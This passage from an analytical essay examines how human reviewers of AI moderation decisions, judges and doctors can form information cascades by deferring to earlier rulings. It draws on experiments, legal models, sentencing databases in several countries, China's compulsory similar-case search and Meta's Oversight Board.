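| One reviewer judges alone | 30% | 58% |
| A late reviewer sees the earlier rulings | 25% | 100% |
| Eleven reviewers judge alone and the majority decides | 8% | 86% |

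Two people who judge alone, each right 70% of the time, agree in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), which looks bad in an audit. But combining the judgments of 11 such people gives far better rulings than the line of people who never disagree.

Suppose a panel shows 11 removals and no restorations. If the 11 reviewers judged independently, the odds that removal is right are (0.7 / 0.3)¹¹, or about 11,000 to 1. If they ruled one after another and could see the earlier rulings, the odds are 3 to 1. The panel looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer who forgets that colleagues could see earlier rulings will be far too confident.

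In a line that has wrongly settled on removal, about 70% of later reviewers privately think the photograph should stay up. Their opinions are the evidence needed to find the error, but the store of rulings doesn't record them. If those reviewers were tested for consistency with the panel in view, they would score perfectly. Comparing two offices with separate stores would reveal more, because each office would agree completely within itself, but the two would settle on opposite rulings about 37% of the time.

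The AI system's own decision can start a cascade before any person has ruled. Suppose reviewers, whose own judgment is right 70% of the time, can see that decision and know that the system is right on 72% of such cases. Even the first reviewer should then follow the system when they disagree with it, and every later reviewer will do the same. All the stored rulings will copy the AI's answer and be right 72% of the time, less often than if the reviewers had never seen that answer. An organisation that cited this agreement as proof that the AI was accurate would be counting the AI's answer many times over.

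A slightly better-informed colleague who rules first has the same effect, and some courts have arranged their voting to avoid it. According to the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some modern courts, such as those of the US Navy, use a similar order. A panel that puts the most senior reviewer's ruling at the top reverses this order.

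### When the model stops applying

Real cases differ, so a reviewer who sees two matching removals should go back to their own judgment once there is more than about an 11% chance that the new case deserves the opposite answer, whether because its facts are different or because the platform has changed the rule since the earlier rulings. Careful reviewers would therefore fall into a cascade only when the precedents are recent and closely matched. Hurried reviewers may not check how well the precedents match, and the cascade can then spread to cases where they should have used their own judgment.

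Whether later reviewers can see the reasons for earlier rulings matters even more. If the second reviewer wrote "I would have kept this, but I was torn and followed the first ruling", the third would know that the evidence was balanced. If every private judgment is visible, a long enough line of reviewers will almost certainly reach the right answer. But written reasons help only if they report what the reviewer thought. "Consistent with earlier rulings" adds no information, and judges in the war crimes experiment often cited a precedent that had no detectable effect on their votes.

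The model also leaves out appeals and later feedback. Suppose people appeal 5% of wrong removals to a body that judges independently and is right 90% of the time. That body would catch a mistaken line of rulings after about 22 wrong removals on average (1 / (0.05 × 0.9)). Mistakes that lead to no appeal and no visible harm would last longer.

In some settings, only rejections can cascade, because a single acceptance ends the process. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the example of an article that several journals have rejected. If each new referee knows about the earlier rejections, the article becomes increasingly hard to place. Someone who keeps reapplying for a benefit could be in the same position if each official sees the previous refusals.

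Whether a mistake persists also depends on the form of the ruling. A decision to keep or remove a post doesn't show how close the decision was. If reviewers can choose any length of suspension, one who has doubts may choose nine days instead of twelve, and the next reviewer can learn from that choice. According to the 2021 review, cascades generally do not occur when decisions respond to even small differences in private judgment. The anchoring experiments suggest that earlier rulings may influence amounts more strongly than yes-or-no decisions, but the amounts still provide some evidence of what each reviewer thought. Asking for a confidence rating with each yes-or-no ruling would preserve similar evidence.

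Cascades are also fragile. Once the odds on removal have stuck at 3 to 1, a published expert opinion against removal is enough to make the next reviewer rely on their own view again, even if that opinion is no more reliable than one reviewer's judgment. Conformity enforced by punishment is much harder to change. If supervisors mark reviewers down for departing from precedent, or the precedent is binding, reviewers may have to follow it despite good evidence against it.

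### Does case law drift or improve?

Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, apply similar reasoning to appeals courts trying to work out how a supreme court would read the law. Each court has some information of its own and sees what other appeals courts decided in similar cases. Those decisions are not binding, but later courts in the model rely increasingly on them and less on their own information. The paper's example is a law that courts had found constitutional until the US Supreme Court struck down one of its basic provisions. This fits the model, but several courts could also have made the same mistake independently.

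Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, are more optimistic, because judges in their model can distinguish earlier cases and so make the law depend on additional facts. In their example, an unleashed dog has bitten someone, and the courts must decide when the owner is liable. The owner should be liable when the dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place, each measured from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1.

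The first case raises only the dog's temperament, so the first judge can set only a threshold for aggressiveness. A threshold of 0.5 leads to the wrong result in 25% of cases, because it excuses the owner of a gentle dog on a packed playground and makes the owner of a fierce dog liable in an empty forest. A later judge must respect that threshold but can distinguish new cases by location. If owners of gentle dogs become liable where crowding is above 0.75, and owners of fierce dogs escape liability where it is below 0.25, the error rate falls to 12.5%.

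In this model, a later ruling can reduce the error caused by an extreme first ruling, but some of it still remains. If the first judge makes every owner liable, the rule is wrong half the time. A balanced second judge who has to build on that precedent can reduce the error rate only to 25%, twice what it would have been if the first ruling had also been balanced.

Gennaioli and Shleifer also assume that some judges favour owners and others favour victims. Distinguishing still improves the law on average, as long as it takes judges little effort, because their biases tend to offset one another while the facts they add stay in the law. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo Theorem, after an American judge who made a similar argument in 1921. Disagreement helps up to a point, since a judge who is content with a precedent has less reason to refine it. The law reaches its best possible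 form only if all judges are unbiased, distinguishing takes little effort, and wrongly blaming an owner harms society exactly as much as wrongly excusing one.

The main difference between the two models is that later reviewers in a cascade only repeat the earlier ruling, whereas Gennaioli and Shleifer's judges add a relevant fact. A reviewer of the bombing photograph might similarly add that news images deserve different treatment from mockery. Drawing such a distinction takes time, and a moderator with thirty seconds per case may let a poor precedent stand unless they strongly disagree with it. Gennaioli and Shleifer's model also rules out distinctions based on irrelevant facts, which an organisation would have to prevent in some other way.

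In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer traced 465 American appellate decisions from 1970 to 2005 on when people in construction disputes can sue for purely financial losses. The law did not settle and developed differently in different states, which fits neither a permanent cascade nor steady improvement. The states may have diverged because of their first rulings, or because their judges had different values or heard different disputes.

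Lindquist and Cross (2005) tested the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of judges to novelists who each write one chapter of the same book, which implies that later judges should have less and less freedom. They found that judges seemed freer to follow their ideological preferences as precedents accumulated. A likely reason is that a large body of cases contains support for almost any result. The same could happen with many thousands of stored rulings, especially if reviewers run their own searches and stop when they find a ruling they like.

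### Cascades in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the model because, unlike an office manager, they know what each participant privately saw. In a typical test, the experimenter randomly chooses one of two urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. Each participant privately sees one ball from the chosen urn, hears all the earlier guesses, and then guesses which urn it is.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt's 1997 experiment used lines of six people, each with private evidence that was right two-thirds of the time. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the experiment's 45 sequences. But participants whose private evidence contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, which perfectly rational people would not do in the basic model.

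Goeree and colleagues ran much longer sequences in 2002 and 2003, with students at two California universities. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. Cascades formed in every sequence, but they lasted to the end in only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of 116 sequences of 40. The average sequence contained three to eight cascades, depending on the set-up, because new ones kept forming after the old ones broke.

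In 84% of the breaks, the person who departed from the cascade had seen evidence against it. Such breaks tend to end wrong cascades sooner than correct ones. Suppose private judgments are 70% accurate and a reviewer who disagrees with the precedents departs from them a quarter of the time. Reviewers will then depart from a correct line of precedents in 7.5% of rulings (0.3 × 0.25) and from a wrong one in 17.5% (0.7 × 0.25). On average, the wrong line will last about 6 rulings before someone breaks it, and the correct one about 13.

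"Self-correcting" overstates the result somewhat, though. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct only about 21% of the time, so most wrong cascades soon formed again. When a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. Errors became less common over time, but a single departure from a wrong cascade was usually not enough to correct it. Similarly, a reviewer who restores a photograph after ten removals may be right and still not change what colleagues do next.

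The students did not answer to a manager, and the experimenter revealed the right urn after every round. Reviewers may worry about having to justify a departure from an earlier ruling, and in content moderation they seldom learn the right answer. Both differences suggest that mistakes would last longer at work than in the laboratory. Variation between real cases has the opposite effect, because it gives reviewers a legitimate reason to rule differently.

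### Do people follow others too little?

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from 13 such experiments to see whether participants gave earlier decisions enough weight. The average player abandoned their own evidence only when the odds against it were better than 2 to 1, although a player maximising their earnings would have done so as soon as the odds passed 1 to 1. When following others paid better, most players stuck with their own evidence and lost money.

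Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, agree about the direction of the error but think Weizsäcker overstated its size. Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of private evidence from the data, although the experimenters had set it in advance and told the players what it was. Chance differences between the estimates and the true values made some sensible choices look like mistakes. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions. Players followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them.

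This can be consistent with the research on automation bias, in which people often accepted wrong advice, because people can give advice too little weight on average and still follow it in many cases where it is wrong. People typically give advice a weight of 0.3, when the best weight for an equally good adviser is 0.5, which fits the results of the urn experiments. However, participants in those experiments knew exactly how reliable their evidence was. A moderator who is unsure what a vague rule means doesn't know this and may defer more easily.

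Stubbornness also has a benefit that Weizsäcker's measure leaves out. A player who follows their own evidence when the odds are against it will be wrong more often, but later players can learn something from their choice. When a reviewer does this, the person whose case is being decided bears the added risk of error, while the benefit goes to people whose cases come later. An organisation should be reluctant to ask appellants to accept that risk when it can collect independent judgments in other ways.

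### Early popularity and early votes

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) studied choices that depend on taste, unlike the urn experiments, where everyone knew that one answer was right. They let more than 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

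The same songs ended up with different rankings in different worlds. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the correlation between worlds as positive but very low. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but luck had a large effect on the rest. By analogy, precedents may have most influence on borderline posts, which a moderation system is most likely to escalate. The analogy is limited because a reviewer is supposed to apply a rule, whereas a song can become popular without anybody making a mistake.

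Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested whether one false early signal has a lasting effect. On a news discussion site, they randomly gave some new comments an extra vote up or down and left others alone. The first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes also attracted some further down-votes, but other users offset these with extra up-votes, so the fake down-votes had no lasting effect on average.

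This is good causal evidence that an early judgment can persist among thousands of later ones, because the comments that got the extra vote were chosen at random. It also suggests that people may correct one kind of mistake but not the opposite kind. Moderators might, for example, be more willing to undo a harsh ruling than a lenient one. An organisation that tests its panel should therefore include both rulings that are too harsh and rulings that are too lenient. Voting on a comment is quicker and less consequential than deciding an appeal, so the effect on appeals is probably a different size.

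### Repeated mistakes in medicine

Radiologists often read an earlier report on the same patient before they interpret a new scan. They use the term "satisfaction of report" for missing an abnormality because they relied on a colleague's report that had also missed it. Young Kim and Liem Mansfield (2014), in *Fool Me Twice*, classified the errors in more than 600 examinations with delayed diagnoses at their own hospital and attributed about 6% of those errors to this cause.

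Such case reviews show that the problem occurs, but they cannot measure how much harm earlier reports cause. The person classifying an error has to infer why a colleague overlooked something, and the colleague might have overlooked it even without reading the earlier report. A collection of delayed diagnoses also leaves out patients whose disease a radiologist found because they had read in an earlier report where to look.

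Bikhchandani and colleagues give two other medical examples in their 2021 review. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them, and surgical fads have spread among doctors who relied on what their colleagues were doing. A patient who doesn't know why others refused a kidney can mistake a refusal unrelated to its quality for a warning about it, just as a reviewer can misread an earlier ruling given without reasons. These examples are observational, so they too could have other explanations.

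The closest medical experiment is the one in which some pathologists abandoned correct estimates after seeing a wrong one. But the wrong estimate came from an AI system, and nobody showed the resulting mistakes to other doctors. A direct experiment would randomly give radiologists a correct earlier report, a mistaken one or none, then show their reports to a second group to test whether the mistake becomes less or more common.

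### Trying out remedies in the model

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers who are torn between earlier rulings and their own reading of the case to follow their own reading. In the model, this replaces the second reviewer's coin toss and makes the first two rulings fully informative, which reduces the share of lines that end up wrong from 25% to about 16%. Many people may already do this, since participants in Goeree and colleagues' experiment followed their own evidence in 85% of evenly balanced cases.

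Recording independent first judgments helps more. Suppose 11 reviewers decide the first 11 similar cases without seeing one another's rulings, and later reviewers adopt the majority's answer. The first 11 cases will contain about 3.3 wrong rulings on average, compared with 2.9 if the reviewers had seen earlier rulings. After that, the error rate is 8% instead of 25%, which offsets the extra early errors within three more cases. The early appellants would get inconsistent outcomes, but the organisation could avoid this by waiting for all 11 judgments before notifying anyone.

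Blind re-review suits an existing store of rulings. The organisation picks a line of matching rulings, removes the outcomes and asks several reviewers to judge a case from the line. It flags the precedent if most reviewers disagree with it. The table assumes that 25% of lines are wrong to begin with, as in the model.

| Blind reviews per line | Wrong lines flagged | Correct lines flagged | Flagged lines that are really wrong |
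|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 54% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 95% |

With three reviews, nearly half of the flags are false alarms, so a flag should lead to closer examination, not automatic reversal. Twenty-five reviews are worthwhile for a precedent that governs thousands of posts, but hardly for one that comes up twice a year. An organisation could also track how often reviewers depart from each precedent. At the rates in the earlier example, 200 rulings would include about 35 departures if the precedent is wrong and 15 if it is correct. This requires no extra reviews, but it works only where reviewers feel free to disagree.

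None of these checks will find a mistake that most reviewers share. If 70% of them misread the exception for news, the majority of a blind panel will probably misread it too, and a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. Finding such a mistake takes better evidence, such as expert review or knowledge of what happened afterwards.

Overruling precedents can increase the share of wrong lines if the person overruling them knows no more than anyone else. Suppose a supervisor whose judgment is right 70% of the time overrules every precedent they disagree with. They will correct 70% of the wrong lines but also reverse 30% of the correct ones, so the share of wrong lines will rise from 25% to 30%. In the model, replacing precedents with one person's view helps only if that person is right more than about 75% of the time.

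Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, find that when judges overrule to suit their own preferences, the rules become unstable and rarely reach the most efficient form, because the next judge can replace them just as freely. Overruling also discards the information in the earlier ruling, which distinguishing would build on. An organisation could therefore require several independent judgments, or new evidence, before it overrules a precedent and takes the old rulings off the panel.

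## Courts that give judges databases of past decisions

Some courts have given judges searchable records of earlier decisions since the 1980s. Their experience shows what happens to precedent retrieval in daily work over many years, but it is harder to interpret than laboratory results because there were no control groups. Most of the older databases are sentencing information systems, in which a judge enters a few features of a case and sees the sentences other judges gave in cases that share them.

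### Four systems that judges could ignore

| System | What the judge enters | What the program shows |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, since about 1990 | The offence, then features such as plea, age and criminal record | Graphs of the penalties in all matching cases |
| Scotland's High Court, from the 1990s | Features of the offence and the offender | The range of past sentences, with details of individual cases |
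| Canada, late 1980s | The offence and basic facts about the offender | The spread of recent sentences |
| Ireland, from the mid-2000s | The offence and features of the case | Summaries of individual cases |

Use was voluntary in all four places, and only the New South Wales system became a lasting part of judges' work. The state's Judicial Commission, which trains judges, offers the graphs on a site that judges already need for statutes and appeal judgments. Page views suggest heavy use, but they can't show whether a graph changed anyone's sentence.

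The Canadian system failed because judges hardly used it. Anthony Doob, the criminologist who led the project, concluded that trial judges did not much care what other trial judges were doing. They took their idea of the right sentencing range from the courts of appeal, which could change their sentences. Reviewers of AI decisions might ignore colleagues' rulings shown to them for the same reason if only a supervisor's opinion affects them.

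Researchers at the University of Strathclyde, among them Cyrus Tata and Neil Hutton, built the Scottish system with the judges' support, but it fell out of use after the court service took it over. Tata has linked judges' interest in such systems to their fear, which comes and goes, that politicians will otherwise restrict their discretion. In Ireland, lawyers sat in courtrooms and recorded the details of each case, but the summaries they produced, though informative, were few.

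Cai Xilei (蔡曦蕾), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, an article on what China could learn from foreign sentencing databases, concludes that systems in seven countries, including Canada, Australia and Ireland, all made sentencing much more consistent. That is hard to accept for Canada, where judges rarely consulted the database. For the other countries, no published evaluation seems to have compared similar cases decided with and without the database. Comparing judges who used it with those who did not would be misleading, because judges who look up their colleagues' sentences probably already care more about consistency.

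### Why appeal judges distrusted the graphs

In *Wong v The Queen* (2001), Australia's High Court held that statistics showing only the length of past prison sentences are of little use to a judge who does not know the reasons behind those sentences. In a New South Wales appeal in 2010, *Director of Public Prosecutions v De La Rosa*, Justice Carolyn Simpson added that a history of sentences establishes the range that judges have imposed, not that the range is correct. The High Court endorsed this view later that year in *Hili v The Queen* and held that consistency means applying the same legal principles, not imposing numerically equal sentences.

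Judges in New South Wales may therefore consult the statistics, but a sentence is not wrong just because it falls outside the usual range. In the terms used for escalated decisions, the graphs are only weakly advisory.

A good example of what Simpson had in mind soon followed. Parliament had set standard minimum terms for certain serious offences, and from 2004 the state's courts gave those terms too much weight. Patrizia Poletti and Hugh Donnelly, researchers at the Judicial Commission, found in 2010 that sentences for the offences had become harsher and more uniform. The High Court rejected the courts' approach in *Muldrock v The Queen* (2011). Before that ruling, a judge who consulted the graphs would have seen closer agreement than in earlier years and no sign that the courts had misread the law.

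### China's compulsory search

Chinese courts used to forbid judges to cite earlier decisions but now require them to look for some. *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025) traces the change to 2010, when the Supreme People's Court created Guiding Cases, which it selects and edits. The court had published 229 by May 2024. In 2013 it also opened China Judgments Online, now the world's largest database of judgments.

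Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* lists four situations in which Chinese judges have had to search for similar cases since 31 July 2020. They must search before a case goes to a meeting of senior judges or the court's adjudication committee, when the legal rules are unclear or conflict, when a court president or division head asks for it, and in other cases that seem to need it. An AI system might escalate most of these cases, because the answer is doubtful or because someone senior is following the case. According to China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System*, the Supreme People's Court widened the requirement for its own cases in November 2021.

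The guidance ranks the sources that judges must search:

1. Guiding Cases
2. Other model cases that the Supreme People's Court has published, and its own judgments
3. Reference cases and judgments from the high court of the same province
4. Judgments of courts directly above the judge's own, and of that court itself

A judge who finds a similar case at one level does not have to search the next. This saves time, but a judge who finds one match near the top may never learn that twenty colleagues have decided such cases differently. Except for Guiding Cases, judges should give priority to cases from the last three years. This removes rulings made under old rules, but a mistake that judges repeat every year will still appear among the recent cases.

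The judge must then write a report on the search, covering the database, the search method and how the results bear on the case. The report goes into the court's internal file, which the parties and their lawyers cannot read. If a party cites a Guiding Case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. Judges can respond to other cited cases less formally, for example orally at a hearing.

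A good search report includes cases on both sides. *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2022) describes a judge's assistant who supported a proposed holding with decisions from provincial high courts but also cited a contrary decision from one of the Supreme People's Court's circuit courts. A display of only the supporting rulings would have hidden that conflict from the judges.

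### A smaller database of edited cases

In February 2024 China's Supreme People's Court opened the People's Court Case Database, which judges must consult whenever they search for similar cases. It contains edited summaries instead of original judgments. Susan Finder, who runs the Supreme People's Court Monitor, counted 4,338 cases about ten months after the launch. The Monitor's *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People’s Court and Administrative Cases* reports that there were 5,216 reference cases alone by 23 December 2025.

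Lower courts, universities and members of the public can propose cases. Judges in the relevant division of the Supreme People's Court discuss them, a senior leader approves the selection, and the court's research office reviews form and substance. The rules also provide for updating or removing cases that are no longer appropriate. This suits a store of precedents much better than keeping every judgment forever, although a mistake can be corrected only if the selectors notice it.

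The experienced judges Finder asked found the database useful, but several said it held too few cases in any one area to compare. One complained that the summaries omitted too many facts, as well as the names and case numbers needed to find the original judgments. Missing facts make a case harder to distinguish properly. Finder calls the sample of judges unscientific, and the database has grown since.

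Judges may use a reference case in their reasoning but not as the legal basis of a judgment. Even so, their use of the database counts in their performance evaluations, so they have a reason to use cases even when they add little. A count of uses would therefore be a poor measure of how much the cases help.

Judges can also ask a higher court instead of making the comparison themselves. The Court Answers Platform, which opened in July 2023, had received more than 650,000 questions and produced more than 550,000 answers by 29 August 2024. The answers are advisory, and the questions are supposed to be abstract, but users told Finder and her co-author Zeng Yuhang that many are tailored to a particular dispute. The judges who answer hear no argument from the parties, and their court may later hear the appeal. If an appeal reviewer has already told the first reviewer what to decide, agreement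 between the two is a much weaker check on the decision.

### How judges treated the cases they found

In its English notice, in China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020), the Supreme People's Court stresses that judges must comply with Guiding Cases. Xu examined 10,105 judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021, to see how judges treated Guiding Cases and similar-case searches. After removing irrelevant judgments and combining linked ones, Xu found 806 cases or groups of cases that mentioned an identifiable Guiding Case and 2,883 that mentioned a similar-case search.

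Parties cited a Guiding Case in 622 of the 806 cases. Courts are required to respond to these citations, but in 524 cases they did not. They responded in the other 98 but followed the Guiding Case in only 24, or about 4% of the 622. Judges raised a Guiding Case on their own initiative in 173 cases. Xu found no appeal court that had expressly overturned a decision because a lower court failed to follow a Guiding Case, and concludes that Guiding Cases are not binding in practice.

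Courts said even less about other similar cases. In 85% of the cases that mentioned the search, the judgment did not respond to a party's request for a search or to the similar cases a party had submitted. The judges may still have considered those cases, because the search results go into the closed file. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2024) reports an experiment in which precedent influenced judges who rarely mentioned it. But a party who cannot read the search report cannot challenge a bad match or point out a case that the judge missed.

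A past decision's formal rank seems to matter less to judges than whether it came from the court that will hear the appeal. One judge in Xu's sample wrote that a decision of the court directly above had a "weak, latent binding force", although such decisions are at the bottom of the official ranking. This resembles Doob's finding in Canada. Appeal courts also sometimes ordered a new trial because the lower court had not searched for past decisions at all, so they could enforce the duty to search more easily than any duty to follow the decisions found.

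Judges who did discuss Guiding Cases often distinguished them on narrow grounds. In Guiding Case 24, a car hit an elderly pedestrian whose osteoporosis had contributed 25% to the injuries, and the court did not reduce compensation because of it. Later courts declined to apply the case to victims with heart disease or dementia and to injuries outside traffic, such as a child's eye injury from a twig. Some cut compensation by 80% to 90% for earlier illness. Some of these distinctions may be justified, since compulsory traffic insurance has its own purpose. But Xu found that courts treated a single sentence saying the facts differed as a full explanation. Precedents would not really constrain a reviewer who could dismiss any of them that easily.

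Other judges read more into a precedent than it had decided. In Guiding Case 15, the court held three companies jointly liable because they had mixed their staff, business and finances. Some judges later required all three kinds of mixing, although the case had shown only that the three together were enough. This is an example of Schauer's worry that one case can come to stand for a whole class.

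Judges also searched for facts. One used earlier judgments to set a daily rate for the loss of a lorry, which saved the parties the cost of proving it. Others checked how often a consumer had claimed compensation before, to decide whether they were a professional claimant. A reviewer of AI decisions could use past rulings to find a normal amount of compensation. But if the same search showed an appellant's earlier violations, they could influence the decision on a post that should be judged on its own.

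### Alerts when a judgment departs from similar ones

Some Chinese courts also check draft judgments. The Diplomat (2019) described systems that automatically warned a judge's superiors when a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases, mainly in criminal sentencing. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which draws on fieldwork and court documents, reports that judges must justify such departures to court leaders before proceeding. Some platforms propose a correction.

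Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges begin with the outcome the system recommends and then look for precedents to justify it, and unusual cases end up in standard templates. Judges in one Jiangsu court described a program that drafts whole judgments as offering "multiple-choice justice". The fieldwork is good evidence of how the pressure works, but the size of the effect is unknown because Luo does not report how often alerts changed drafts. Not every court has a mature system, either. *从经验理性到数字理性* (2024), an article by Xiao Kai (肖凯) and two other judges from a Shanghai district court, still proposes better deviation warnings as a remedy for weaknesses in software that pushes similar cases to judges.

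An alert can improve decisions only if judges respond differently to justified and mistaken departures from past decisions. Suppose 100 drafts trigger alerts, 50 because the judge made a mistake and 50 because the case was unusual. If judges change half the drafts in each group to match past decisions, just to avoid an awkward conversation, they correct 25 mistakes and make 25 sound decisions wrong. Accuracy hasn't improved, but the number of departures has halved, so a manager who looked only at consistency would conclude that the alerts worked.

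*量刑自由裁量权的边界* (Wu Yuhao 吴雨豪, 2021), a study of the limits of sentencing discretion, proposes monitoring judges over many cases instead. It analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, assault and traffic offences, and found that which judge decided the case explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed near the collective norm, but a small number departed from it significantly, some of them for several offences.

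Wu's method lets a judge depart from the norm in one unusual case without attracting attention. However, it detects general severity much better than pattern noise, which can cancel out in a judge's average. It also cannot reveal a mistake that most judges share.

### Did sentences become more consistent?

No published study appears to isolate the effect of China's compulsory search of past decisions. The nearest evidence is a study of 5,839 robbery and 12,243 theft judgments from 2018 to 2021. Researchers used software to measure how similar each pair of cases was in its facts and reasoning, then tested whether similar cases received similar sentences.

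Judges' reasoning was more consistent than their sentences, and the gap was wider in complex cases. Two judges could give similar explanations and still choose different prison terms. The researchers nevertheless describe both as consistent more often than not. Their results cannot show whether the compulsory search helped, because it began more than halfway through the study period and they report on the period as a whole.

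Chen (2024), in *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?*, found a similar pattern in 523 judgments. More similar cases had more similar reasoning, but the sentences imposed were not significantly closer. This result does not establish Chen's conclusion that Chinese courts do not yet treat like cases alike. Two judgments can share nearly all their words and differ in the one fact that matters, like the two deletion requests of which only one involved a legal hold. If the software measures legal similarity badly, even consistent judges could appear inconsistent.

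Legal scholars who work from cases and doctrine also raise concerns. Sun Haibo (孙海波, 2024), in *司法类案运用的困境及突破*, an article on the obstacles to using similar cases, says the system has had some success but that inconsistent rulings in similar cases are an increasingly serious problem. More searching could make inconsistencies easier to notice, so an increase in complaints would not prove that judges had become less consistent.

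### Why a before-and-after comparison would mislead

If researchers found that theft sentences varied less after July 2020, a change in the mix of cases might explain it. Suppose half of all thefts deserve 6 months and half deserve 36. Perfectly consistent judges will then produce sentences with a standard deviation of 15 months. If the 36-month cases fall to a tenth of the total, the standard deviation drops to 9 months without any judge behaving differently.

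Courts also do not publish every judgment. Xu cites estimates that China Judgments Online covers up to 70% of judgments in some years or regions, but coverage fell below 10% in some areas of law from about 2021. If courts withheld the most extreme 10% of sentences, half from each end of a bell curve, the standard deviation of the rest would be about 21% lower. Nobody knows whether courts select in this way, but coverage dropped soon after the search became compulsory, which makes it hard to compare sentences from before and after.

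Other reforms changed sentences in the same years. Lin and Li explain in *Bindingness or Determinacy* that, under a 2018 law, courts should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommended sentence when a defendant pleads guilty and accepts punishment. Judges' sentences could then be more consistent because prosecutors had agreed on what to recommend. A study of more than two million judgments from 2016 to 2021, *认罪认罚从宽适用常态化之实效检验*, found that the same reform made sentences milder for minor crimes but not for serious ones. Most provinces also replaced human assignment of cases with random or machine-learning assignment between 2014 and 2020, changing which judges heard which cases.

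If courts adopt a reform at different times, researchers could deal with some of these problems by comparing courts that have it with those that do not yet. Chen, Chen and Yang (2025), in *Women in the Courtroom*, used this approach with 6 million civil judgments from 2014 to 2018 and found that women's disadvantage in winning cases shrank as courts broadcast more hearings live. The national search rule cannot be studied this way because it began everywhere on the same day. Earlier local pilots and courts' installation of their own search or alert software might allow such a comparison if courts released the dates and the search reports.

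Even then, the comparison would measure only how far judges agree, because nobody has an independent list of the right sentences. Appeals are a poor substitute where the appeal court has helped shape the decision. In New South Wales, sentences were more uniform for several years, and it took a ruling on the law to show that they rested on a mistake.

### What to show reviewers, and whether to make them look

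The Canadian and Chinese experiences suggest that compulsory searches only partly solve the problem of disuse. A rule can make judges search and write a report, but it cannot make them compare the cases carefully. A duty to look at past cases also needs to be kept separate from a duty to follow them. China's written rules make most similar cases advisory, but an alert to a superior can make them nearly binding. An organisation could require reviewers to open the panel without asking them to justify every departure to the person who assesses their work.

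The number of cases reviewers see also matters. Suppose past suspensions for one type of violation have a standard deviation of 12 days. If two reviewers each see three of them picked at random, the averages of their two sets will typically differ by about 8 days. If reviewers give those averages much weight, showing the cases will add noise to their decisions. Showing everyone the same three cases removes this difference, but the average of those three will typically be 5 or 6 days away from the true average. That error will pull all the reviewers in the same wrong direction. A graph of all past suspensions largely avoids both problems.

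Graphs are much less useful for yes-or-no decisions. If a reviewer must keep or remove a photograph, a graph of past decisions shows only two totals, so individual cases with their facts and reasons are more useful. For suspensions or compensation, the best display may be the Scottish one, where a judge could see the whole range and then look at the cases behind it.

AI review most resembles the Chinese arrangement in who controls it. The organisation chooses the search program, can log what reviewers open and can penalise those who depart from the norm, while the person appealing usually sees none of this. Reviewers also have less protection than judges in New South Wales, who can disregard a graph without risking their jobs. Even a busy judge normally has evidence and arguments from two sides, and writes a judgment that someone can appeal. A moderator with a few seconds and two sentences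 from the appellant has less reason to reject a poor precedent, so the pressure to conform that Luo describes could be stronger for moderators.

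## How online platforms and users of AI agents reuse past rulings

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds the Oversight Board, which reviews a few of the disputes that users and Meta send it. The Board decides whether each post should stay up and publishes its reasons. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), its earlier decisions have "precedential value" and are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar.

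### Binding on Meta, advisory for the next panel

The force of an Oversight Board decision depends on who applies it and to what. Meta must carry out the decision on the post itself unless that would break the law. A later panel of the Board should find the decision persuasive but may depart from it. When Meta revises its policy on similar posts, the Board's *Bylaws* (2025) require only that the Board's decisions inform the revision. Meta does not have to follow the Board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

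A panel of five members decides each standard case. The Board's staff assign them at random where possible, but at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. The panel receives the user's statement, Meta's history of the case, Meta's policy reasons and any outside information that members request. The bylaws do not include earlier rulings in this package, so members and staff have to find relevant ones themselves. But the bylaws suggest that users look at the Board's earlier decisions when they write their statements, so an appellant can point the panel to a helpful precedent.

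The whole of Meta's Oversight Board reviews a standard decision in draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. Members who decided a similar case can object before a conflicting decision is published. Expedited decisions, which panels must make within 30 days, skip the full-board vote. Summary decisions, which cover cases where Meta has already reversed itself, also skip it. The charter and bylaws do not set out a way to overrule a published decision. Meta can ask the Board to clarify an old decision, but otherwise a mistake may stand until a later case raises the same question.

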